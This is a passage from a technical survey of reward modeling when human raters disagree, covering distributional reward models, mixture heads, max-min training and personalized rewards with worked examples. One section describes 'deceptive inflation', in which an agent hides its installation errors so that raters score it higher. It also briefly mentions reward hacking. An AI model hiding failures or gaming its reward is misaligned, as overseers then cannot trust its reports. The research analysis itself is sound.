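Stable disagreement describes the spread of opinion on one comparison, but it does not give the developer anybody's reward function, or even the average one. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier impossibility results. They prove that under any continuous model of how people choose, anonymous choices cannot reveal how responses rank by average reward.

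A developer can estimate the variance of p, the quantity that repeat labels measure, without asking anyone the same question twice. The developer only needs to know which pairs of choices came from the same person, and the two choices can concern different comparisons. From these pairs, a model can learn to predict how one person's choices go together, including how that person would answer the same comparison twice. Those predictions give the variance of p. The researchers use it to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, though the correction is still an approximation.

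With much richer data, an exact method can recover the average preference across user types. Suppose there are two equally common types, and one user of each type judges every comparison. One type values A more than B by 2, and the other values B more than A by 1, so A's average advantage is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both users pick A with probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.237, and both pick B with probability 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.087. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, 2.72, is 1, which is the sum of the two types' differences. Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average, whereas pooling all the choices would give 0.30.

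This calculation uses only the comparisons on which both types agree, about a third of the total, and discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues study a broad class of methods that train the policy directly. They prove that with more than three types, any method in this class that converges to the best policy for average reward must also ignore every comparison with a dissenting vote.

That does not justify deleting disputed comparisons from ordinary datasets. The proof requires a vote from every type of rater on every comparison, and a handful of raters from a mostly high-income pool would not provide that. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute.

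They also tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test cases, and the DPO policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The types were known in advance and differed only in the length they preferred, so the gain on human preferences could be quite different.

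In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study the harder problem of recovering the whole mix of preferences in a population. They prove that choices between two responses are not enough in their setting, but rankings of three or more can be.

Rankings can distinguish populations that have the same pairwise splits and the same τ. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three responses A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A. In another population, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair of responses splits 50–50 in both populations, and every rater would repeat her choice, so τ is 1 for every pair. But everyone in the first population ranks B second, so a policy that always gave B would be a compromise for all of them. In the second population, a third of the raters rank B first and a third rank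 it last, so the same policy would give a third of them their last choice.

### Raters who lack relevant facts

A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might think any mention of it is clutter and choose the response without it every time. But she also wants to afford college, and the response that mentions the grant would help her. On this objection, her choice expresses a mistaken belief, and counting it as another true reward confuses what she wants with what she thinks will get it.

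The formal definition of hidden context allows this confusion because z can also stand for ignorance. Fixing z at "has not heard of the grant" yields a reward function that penalizes useful information. Repeat labels do not prevent the confusion. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ can reflect lasting differences in how raters interpret a task, as well as differences in their values.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed the theory of such mistakes in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees only part of what an AI system did. She forms a belief about the rest and judges the behavior by its expected value under that belief. Even if her values are correct, training maximizes how good the behavior looks to her rather than how good it is.

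Suppose one agent installs software successfully 60% of the time and displays an error message when it fails. Another succeeds only 50% of the time but hides its errors. A rater who sees no error thinks there is a 90% chance that the software works, and one who sees an error knows that it doesn't. If a working installation is worth 1, the agent that displays errors gets an average rating of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the agent that hides them gets 0.9. Switching to the second agent raises the average rating by 0.36 but lowers the average true value by 0.1.

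Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system gives up real value to make its good work more visible, for example by filling a log with detail the user doesn't need. They prove that a policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best policy.

Now suppose half the raters read only the log, while the other half also test the software. When shown two failed installations, the raters who read only the log consistently prefer the one that hides its error. Those who test the software prefer the one that displays it, because they can see what to fix. Stable disagreement is at its maximum of 1, although all the raters want the same thing.

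Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguish uncertainty caused by too little context from disagreement caused by different perspectives, and argue that each needs its own remedy. A developer could measure stable disagreement before and after giving all raters the same missing facts, and add only the preferences that persist to the set of candidate true rewards. This seems the best test available when the facts are few and easy to check. It is harder to apply when raters dispute which facts matter, or when the person who selects the facts can steer the result.

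Another reply is to correct for the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that if a developer knows what each rater saw and how she interprets it, the rater's choices sometimes determine her true reward up to a constant. In other cases, several rewards remain possible. This correction is demanding because the developer must also know how each rater forms her beliefs.

The objection has a limit, because raters often know things that the developer doesn't. A student who can't pay for college without help has context about her own needs that is hidden from the reward model, and giving her more information would not remove her reason for wanting to hear about the grant. In *Hidden Consensus*, the raters' knowledge of local history and practice likewise supported answers that an outsider might mark as errors.

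Showing everyone the same facts separates these cases. Once the raters who read only the log learn which installations failed, they should stop preferring the one with the hidden error, and τ for that comparison should fall from 1 toward 0. But the college-advice company's high-income customers would still have no use for the Pell Grant even if the company explained it to every student. If the vote stayed at 80 to 20 and each student gave the same answer when asked again, τ would remain 0.64.

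## Mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels: learning a distribution of rewards

Asking raters the same question twice can show whether their disagreement is stable, but few datasets include repeat answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose changing the reward model. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a distribution of rewards rather than a single number. The distribution is meant to show how the reward varies with the hidden context.

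The main test case is Anthropic's 2022 data with the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons merged. The hidden context is which of the two objectives a rater was judging by, and each objective is a candidate true reward. A detailed answer to a dangerous request does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, a conflict that a single score would hide.

### Two versions of the model

The *mean-and-variance* version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, which together describe a normal distribution, or bell curve. To predict a comparison, it assumes that each response's reward is an independent draw from its own distribution and that the higher draw wins:

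P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. When a rater prefers a to b, the training loss is −log P(a beats b), so training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous. One response complies, and its reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The other refuses, and its reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The complying response has the higher reward with probability Φ(0.5/2.06), or about 60%. The loss is 0.52 if the rater chose the complying response and 0.91 if the rater chose the refusal.

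The *categorical* version doesn't assume a bell curve. It gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) × (1 if uᵢ > uⱼ, ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise)

This version can assign half the probability to a reward at the bottom of the scale and half to one at the top, which seems right for a response that is both very helpful and very harmful. A bell curve with the same mean would peak in the middle, even though the response wouldn't score near the middle on either objective.

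A single win rate isn't enough to identify which response is disputed. Swapping the two standard deviations in the first formula would leave the complying response's win rate at 60%. Comparisons with other responses can identify the disputed one. Against a poor response with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the complying response would win 83% of the time if its own standard deviation were 2, and 99.8% if it were 0.5. A disputed response therefore loses to weak responses more often than a less disputed response with the same mean. When comparisons are sparse, the reward model has to estimate the standard deviation from similar responses.

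### Measuring hidden context with r²

To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r², a standard measure from regression:

r² = variance of the mean rewards / (variance of the mean rewards + average variance within a response)

The first variance measures how much average reward differs between responses, and the second measures how much a typical response's reward changes with the hidden context. If they are 3 and 1, r² is 0.75, and hidden context accounts for the remaining quarter of the variation.

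DPL can also identify individual responses whose utility depends on context. In a synthetic test, each response was a number from 0 to 1, and its utility was that number if it was below 0.8. From 0.8 upward, the utility was twice the number in half of the contexts and zero in the rest. Expected utility kept rising smoothly, but its variance across contexts jumped at 0.8. A standard reward model matched the Borda count and underrated the responses from 0.8 upward, although they had the highest expected utility. DPL gave these responses much wider distributions than it gave the others.

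The researchers recommend reading the responses with the widest distributions to find out what causes the spread. This matters because their definition of hidden context includes random errors. A low r² shows that judgments vary for reasons missing from the reward model's input, but it doesn't show that the raters hold stable, opposing views.

### Choosing responses by a low quantile

A developer can also choose responses cautiously by ranking them on a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. A response's reward falls below its 0.01 quantile in only 1% of contexts. For a normal distribution, this quantile is μ − 2.33σ, which gives the following values for the two responses to the dangerous request.

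| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2.33 × 2 = −3.66 |
| Refuses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.5 = −0.66 |

The mean favors complying and the low quantile favors refusing. In this example, every quantile below about 0.37 gives the same answer as 0.01.

If the hidden contexts are two objectives, the bottom of a response's reward distribution is its reward under the objective it serves worse. Ranking responses by the 1% quantile then favors the one whose lower reward is highest, but ignores contexts rarer than 1%.

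This caution doesn't always protect the people with the most at stake. In the original Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant was worth −1 to high-income students and 10 to low-income students, and leaving it out was worth 0 to everyone. The 0.01 quantile is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so the cautious rule favors leaving it out.

Now suppose we set each student's zero at the response that mentions the grant. Leaving it out is then worth 1 to high-income students and −10 to low-income students, so the cautious rule selects the response that mentions it. Neither the students' preferences nor the strength of those preferences has changed. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they can't determine which zero is correct. To justify using a low quantile, a developer therefore has to say what counts as a neutral outcome for each person. Refusing is a plausible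 neutral outcome for a dangerous request, but there is no equally obvious one for financial aid advice.

### The 2023 experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL in 2023 on reward models built from Llama-2-7B, a small and now outdated language model. They first used Anthropic's labels unchanged and found that the objective wasn't really hidden. Most prompts in the helpfulness data were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behavior. A reward model could therefore predict the objective from the prompt and score responses by the matching standard.

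To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When judging by the human rater's objective, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label 63% of the time. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the raters about as often, but half of the labels were still rough substitutes for human judgments. The relabeling also made the hidden conflict sharper than in the original data.

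Both versions of DPL detected the change.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the objective hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The drop in r² is informative, but the individual values are harder to interpret. The categorical model gives the harmlessness labels alone an r² of 0.53, the same value that the mean-and-variance model gives the mixture. Part of the gap between the two models may come from a term in the categorical model's training that rewards spread-out distributions. A developer who found an r² of 0.53 in a new dataset would need a comparable dataset with a single objective to know whether that was low, and a developer who never recorded the objective probably wouldn't have one.

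The researchers then counted how often a reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one. They used 187 prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, each with one response of each kind. They also used separate test data to measure how often the model's scores matched human raters' judgments about which of two responses was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
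|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response more than half the time, since answering a request usually looks more helpful than refusing it. The model trained only on harmlessness rarely preferred the harmful response, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would still prefer the harmful response in a quarter of cases, where choosing that response would raise the pooled reward but lower the harmlessness reward.

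Learning a distribution did not by itself reduce the rate of harmful choices. When responses were ranked by mean reward, the categorical DPL model scored the harmful response higher in 60 of the 187 pairs and the mean-and-variance model in 57, compared with 47 for the standard model. Ranking by the low quantile reduced these counts to 25 for the categorical model and 38 for the mean-and-variance model. The evidence for the mean-and-variance model is weak, because its count is only nine lower than the standard model's.

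Using the low quantile lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two percentage points compared with the standard model. The benefit seems to outweigh this loss, but the test scored reward models only on fixed pairs of responses, and nobody trained a policy on the low quantile. Training would push a policy toward whatever scores highest, including harmful responses whose spread the reward model underestimates. The results on fixed pairs don't show how often this would happen.

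### Why separate distributions don't show who loses

DPL learns a separate distribution for each response, so it doesn't record whether the same raters like both of two responses. Suppose responses A and B are each worth 1 to half of the raters and 0 to the rest.

| Population | First half: A | First half: B | Second half: A | Second half: B | Losing share if A is replaced by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
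| Same half likes both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Opposite halves like them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

In both populations, each response has the same reward distribution, half at 0 and half at 1. So DPL would describe the two populations identically, even though replacing A with B affects nobody in the first and makes half of the raters worse off in the second.

A mixed policy also affects the two populations differently. If an assistant flips a coin between A and B, each rater in the first population still gets 1 or 0, depending on which half they belong to, while everyone in the second gets 0.5 on average.

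More comparisons wouldn't distinguish the two populations if raters had to choose. If we added a third response, C, worth 0.5 to everyone, every pair would split 50–50 in both populations, assuming raters with no preference choose at random. Letting raters mark ties would help here, because everyone in the first population would call A and B equal.

Ties aren't always enough, because an assistant answers many requests. Suppose a developer changes the answers to two equally common kinds of request, and each change gives 60% of users a reward of 1 and the other 40% a reward of −1. If the same people dislike both changes, 40% of users lose overall. If nobody dislikes both, 80% of users gain on one kind of request and lose equally on the other, the remaining 20% gain on both, and nobody loses overall. The separate distributions and the pooled comparisons are the same in both cases.

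DPL's prediction formula also builds in the assumption that the rewards of two responses vary independently. If their correlation across contexts is ρ, the denominator should be

√(σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b))

and DPL in effect sets ρ to zero. This assumption fails even in the synthetic test. When two disputed responses meet there, the same hidden context affects both. The higher-numbered one wins in half of the contexts and ties in the other half, so its win rate is 75%. Independent draws from the correct distributions would give 62.5%. A DPL model can match the observed rate only by learning distributions that are somewhat wrong.

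Estimating the correlation requires knowing which judgments of different responses came from the same person. Fitting a separate reward to each identified rater keeps that information, but pooling the comparisons discards it.

### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Even with independent draws, comparisons don't fully determine the distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Gaussian reward models, another name for the mean-and-variance version. The predicted choices stay the same if we add the same constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For the dangerous request, means of 1 and 0.5 with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 predict the same choices as means of 110 and 105 with standard deviations of 20 and 5.

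Neither change affects the two main uses of DPL. The value of r² stays the same because both of its variances scale by the same factor, and the ranking of responses stays the same because all the quantiles shift and stretch together. But the proof does show that the numbers can't be interpreted on their own. For example, a standard deviation of 2 is neither large nor small, and a developer can't use it as a fixed cutoff or compare it with a standard deviation from another reward model.

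Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding labels for single responses. Each label shows whether a response is good enough to pass a low threshold, τ₁, and a high threshold, τ₂. These thresholds are the anchors. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of passing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on a standard normal distribution, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and the complying response passes the first 69% of the time and the second 31% of the time. Then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 1. One threshold would not be enough, because a 69% chance of passing it could come from a slightly good response with little spread or a very good one with a lot of spread.

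The reward model learns to predict the comparisons and whether each response falls below, between or above the two thresholds. The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true means and standard deviations as both kinds of data grow. The smaller dataset limits the accuracy, so many comparisons can't make up for having few anchor labels.

Existing datasets rarely contain human anchor labels, so in the experiments the researchers instead made labels by applying two thresholds to scores from another reward model, Skywork, or from two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. A single score either passes a threshold or doesn't, so these labels don't directly show how many people would find a response acceptable. They tie the reward model's scale to the scoring model's rating of quality. Measuring the spread among raters would require labels from the raters.

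With that caveat, anchors made the reward models more accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The researchers trained the models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets with more than one judgment per comparison. After training on MultiPref, a standard Bradley–Terry model was 71.7% accurate, a Gaussian model without anchors was 73.2% accurate, and Gaussian models with anchors were between 78.4% and 82.1% accurate. Results were less consistent on PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human choices. Among the models trained on MultiPref, the version with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%.

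The standard and Gaussian models in this comparison did not get the anchor labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information a strong judge provides. Without anchors, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations, which were supposed to measure disagreement, partly repeated the quality score. Anchors weakened that correlation, which is better evidence that they do what the theory predicts.

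Fang and colleagues also trained policies from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, then evaluated them on 500 other prompts, using a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the true reward. Scores held up under the anchored rewards but soon fell under the Gaussian reward without anchors, which they attribute to reward hacking. When they instead used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to higher UltraRM scores. Both results support penalizing uncertainty, but UltraRM doesn't score responses separately for each group of raters, so the results can't show whether any group was worse off.

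### Distributions with more than one peak

A Gaussian model has a single peak, which suits raters who differ slightly around a common view but not two opposing camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from image generation that allows any number of peaks. The model starts with a random number and removes noise from it in steps, guided by an encoding of the prompt and response, to produce a reward. Repeating this from 32 random starts gives 32 rewards, which approximate a distribution.

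The researchers built two versions on the same frozen 8-billion-parameter encoder. One learned from 273,000 comparisons, which don't include reward values, so the researchers made up targets for the preferred and rejected responses, a fixed distance apart. The other learned from 569,000 responses, each rated on some of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Ratings give some information about the level of a reward as well as the order, so this version doesn't have to recover a whole distribution from choices alone.

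Wang and colleagues compared the ratings-based version with people's actual disagreements, which neither the 2023 experiment nor the anchor study did. They used responses from HelpSteer2 that several people had rated from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings spanned at least two points for 43% of responses, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

The table shows how far the predicted distributions were from the human ones. The baseline predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the share of ratings at each point on the scale, regardless of how far apart the points are.

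| Attribute and model | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, same prediction for all | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, same prediction for all | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model is closer to the human ratings than the simple baseline is on all three measures for helpfulness, but the baseline is closer on two of the three for correctness. HelpSteer2 has at most five ratings per response, so each human distribution is a rough estimate.

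The model's outputs had separate peaks more often when raters disagreed. For helpfulness, this happened for 55.5% of responses whose ratings spanned two points or more and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of responses on which raters nearly agreed. By these figures, a response with a multi-peaked output has about a 53% chance of a rating gap of two points or more, compared with 43% for any response in the set. Separate peaks are therefore a real but weak sign of disagreement, and a developer who treated every such response as evidence of opposing groups of raters would often be wrong.

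The spread was more useful for spotting unreliable decisions than for ranking responses. Setting aside the 30% of decisions about which the model was least certain raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Ranking every response by its mean reward minus 0.4 standard deviations raised accuracy on the hardest harmlessness test only from 62.5% to 62.8%. For a bell curve, that score is roughly the 34th percentile, which is far less cautious than the 1st percentile used in the 2023 experiment.

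Wang and colleagues also trained a policy, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, rose from 59.4 to 74.8, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two standard reward models. The tests measured overall quality, and nobody asked the people who had disagreed about the original responses whether the new policy was better for them.

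The ratings-based model samples a response's 19 attributes together, so it could learn that very detailed answers tend to be less clear. But it samples each response separately, so it can't show whether the people who rated one response highly would also like another.

### Several complete reward functions

A mixture model keeps those judgments together by learning several reward functions, each of which scores every response. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) give each reward function, or head, a weight that depends on the prompt x:

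P(a beats b) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))

σ is the logistic function, rₖ is the reward from head k, and the weights add up to 1. Two heads are enough to describe both populations in the earlier example. If opposite halves like A and B, one head scores A above B and the other scores B above A. If the same half likes both, each head scores A and B equally, but one scores them above C and the other below C.

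Training may not be able to tell the two populations apart, even if the model can describe both. The pooled comparisons are still the same, and Chidambaram and colleagues proved that choices between two responses can provide too little information to recover a mixture. The weights also aren't reliable estimates of group size, because training includes a term that pushes them toward equality to keep any one head from dominating.

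To test whether the heads would separate preferences, Shen and colleagues hid which attribute each comparison concerned. One of their datasets, RPR, covers nine attributes. They left out training pairs on which every attribute favored the same response, so the data contained more conflict than usual. They then trained ten heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows how often three of the resulting scores picked the better response on an attribute.

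| Score | Clarity | Factual accuracy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pooled reward | 47% | 42% | 68% |
| Head 1 | 9% | 8% | 86% |
| Head 4 | 100% | 96% | 33% |

Heads 1 and 4 reward nearly opposite things. The pooled reward favors creativity and scores the less accurate response higher in 58% of the factual accuracy tests. A policy trained on this reward could therefore become less accurate as its reward rose. Examining the heads separately reveals the conflict between the two heads, which the averages in a model like this would hide.

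Choosing the best head for each attribute gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 65.9% for the pooled reward. But that choice requires knowing the attribute and checking all ten heads against the test answers. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the weights on 50 labeled examples per attribute, along with a sentence describing what the user wanted. Accuracy was 82.2% on RPR. On HelpSteer2, where the attributes conflict less, it was 78.3%, only two points above the pooled reward.

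The paper also proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has a minimum error that grows with the differences between groups. But the proof doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, so the same minimum applies to any prediction made without knowing the group. If half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the best prediction for an unknown rater is 50%, whether the model has one head or ten. A mixture becomes useful once the developer learns something about the user, so the sentence describing the user's wishes is very important.

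Shen and colleagues did not train a policy, and their hidden groups were attributes rather than people. They warn that a head may learn a harmful preference, and suggest using safety datasets to find heads that favor harmful responses and switching those heads off. This would remove a candidate true reward from the set, so the developer would have to judge whether the preference is harmful or only unusual, without being able to tell from the head's scores who holds it or why.

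## Groups with opposed preferences: one policy measured by each group's reward

A model that learns several reward functions can reveal conflicting preferences, but to count who loses from a policy, a developer must also know who holds each preference. In an early experiment where this was known, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024) divided simulated raters into a majority and a minority. They trained one policy on everyone's comparisons and scored it separately for each group.

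### A majority and a minority

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) bases its argument against a single reward on the fact that pooling averages the groups' choices. Suppose 80% of raters pick response A 90% of the time, and the other 20% pick it 10% of the time. The pooled rate for A is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 points from the minority's. If the majority grows to 90% of raters, the minority's distance from the pooled rate grows to 72 points. The paper proves that with two groups, the pooled preference always describes the minority worse as the majority grows.

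Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much less reward a group gets from the pooled policy than from a policy trained for that group alone. The bound is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. It applies only if the group differs from some other group more than all the remaining groups do, so it gives no guarantee for three groups that all differ equally. A group can also get less reward than its ideal policy would give and still be better off than before training, so the bound doesn't prove that training makes any group worse off.

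The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Of the raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

In a larger experiment, the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and had GPT-4 simulate the raters. They tested three pairs of groups with opposite preferences on matters such as level of expertise or writing style. For one pair, they measured how often the pooled reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, it was right 66.8% of the time for the first group and 70.4% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, these figures were 71.6% and 42.0%. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy barely changed, from 68.6% to 68.9%, so a developer who tested the model on the same mix of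 raters would not notice the drop for the second group.

The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge whether the policies' answers beat the original model's according to each group's preferences. The table averages the results over the three pairs of groups.

| Training | Win rate for first group | Win rate for second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
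| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

In all nine tests with unequal groups, the majority preferred the trained policy to the original model. The minority preferred the original model in eight of them. If we assume everyone in a group has the same reward and count a win rate below 50% as a loss, the share of people who lose in those eight tests is one-third, one-seventh or one-eleventh, depending on the mix. This share shrinks as the majority grows, but the people in it tend to lose more often.

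Each test used 50 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and any single result below 50% could be due to chance. Eight out of nine is better evidence, though the tests used the same prompts and judge. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse the answers were.

### Training for the worst-off group

The last row of the table shows the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose. To find the groups first, it starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to the model that makes their choices most probable, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. By the fourth round, every simulated rater was in the right group. The developer has to choose the number of groups, so with two reward models, a third kind of rater would be put in one of the two groups.

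Policy training then estimates each group's expected reward and updates the policy to raise the lowest one, which is why it is called max-min training. In the film review experiment, the trained policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. In the Tulu 2 experiment, both groups preferred the trained model to the original.

The researchers appear to have run max-min training on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the first row. The second group's win rate rose by about four points and the first group's by about one. Each average is based on 150 judgments, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

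Max-min training also needs a way to decide which group is worst off. Adding 10 to every reward for one group would not change its predicted choices, but the algorithm might never again select it as the worst-off group. The developer could avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses a related problem in policy training, where some preferences earn higher rewards because they are easier to satisfy. It normalizes each response's reward using the past mean and standard deviation for the same preference group. The resulting common scale is a convention and does not show which group cares more.

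Measuring gains has a drawback when groups want exactly opposite things. If the college chatbot mentions the Pell Grant half the time, any change makes one income group worse off. Max-min training would therefore leave the policy as it is, even though low-income students have ten times as much at stake. A better solution was possible for the film reviews because a review can be both positive and short.

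Protecting the worst-off can also lower everyone else's reward. Suppose 99 raters get 5 from one policy and 4 from another, while one rater gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Max-min training picks the second policy, which lowers the average from 4.95 to 3.97. If that one rater had misunderstood the task, the others would lose a point each without benefiting anyone. Repeat questions can help identify such mistakes. Working with groups instead of individuals also reduces the influence of a single rater, but a group's average can then hide one member's unusual needs.

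### Personal rewards from shared parts

Learning a separate reward for each person usually takes more labels than anyone provides. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person's reward is a different mixture of a few shared reward functions, called basis rewards. The method learns the basis rewards and each rater's mixture weights together. For a new rater, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and learns only the weights.

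Suppose there are two basis rewards, one for detail and one for simplicity. A long response scores 3 for detail and 0 for simplicity, and a short response scores 0 and 2. A rater who gives detail a weight of w and simplicity a weight of 1 − w values the long response more by

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

so she prefers it if w is above 0.4. Here are five raters.

| Weight on detail | Advantage of the long response | Chance of choosing it |
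|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | 18% |

Together they choose the long response 62% of the time, so the pooled reward favors it by 0.49. If the assistant switches from the short response to the long one, the pooled reward rises, but the losing share is 40%. The same method works for any policy change. A developer needs only the average change in each basis reward and the weights to find out who loses.

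Suppose a new rater chooses the short response over the long one. This choice alone is most probable when her weight on detail, w, is 0. She then chooses a response that scores 4 for detail and 0 for simplicity over one that scores 0 and 1. This second choice has probability σ(5w − 1), and the two choices together are most probable when w is 0.3.

At that weight, she would lose from the switch to long responses. But the standard error is roughly 0.3, and she would gain if her true weight were above 0.4. She would need about 70 equally informative choices before an estimate of 0.3 was two standard errors below 0.4. A few labels can improve predictions on average without showing reliably whether a particular person loses.

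Bose and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. They learned the basis rewards from 643 people, then fitted weights for another 643 using about four examples per person. These rewards predicted 71.0% of the new people's other choices, compared with 61.0% for a pooled reward. On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with 50 examples per new rater, accuracy was at most 66.7%, compared with 64.3% for pooling. For simulated raters, accuracy was 93% or more.

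In LoRe, the weights can't be negative, so every rater must like a change that raises all the basis rewards. The model can represent a rater who dislikes detail only as one who doesn't care about it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the same kind of model but allows negative weights, so raters can want opposite things on the same dimension.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows that a developer can identify the shared parts of people's rewards only if the raters' preferences also vary in directions that could change which response is best. Demographic variety among raters does not by itself guarantee this kind of variation.

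### Personal rating scales

People also differ in how they use a rating scale. One person may give most responses between 60 and 80 out of 100, while another uses the whole range. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps a single pooled reward and converts it into each rater's scores:

predicted score = slope × pooled reward + offset

A slope estimated from a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves it toward the population average, a correction known as shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

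variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of the estimate)

Suppose a rater's estimated slope is 2 and the population average is 10. If the variance of slopes between raters is 9 and the error variance of this estimate is 27, the estimate gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 27) = 0.25. The corrected slope is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8. With more ratings, the error variance would fall and the corrected slope would be closer to 2.

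For 1,394 people in PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a score from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Demographic information could not replace the individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

However, PEBS cannot show who loses. If a rater's slope is positive, her predicted score rises whenever the pooled reward does. All but one of the 1,394 raters had positive slopes, so PEBS would show almost no losers from any policy that raised the pooled reward. This follows from the formula and is not evidence that the raters agree. The same pooled reward correctly predicted only 64% of choices by people left out of its training.

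### Adapting without retraining

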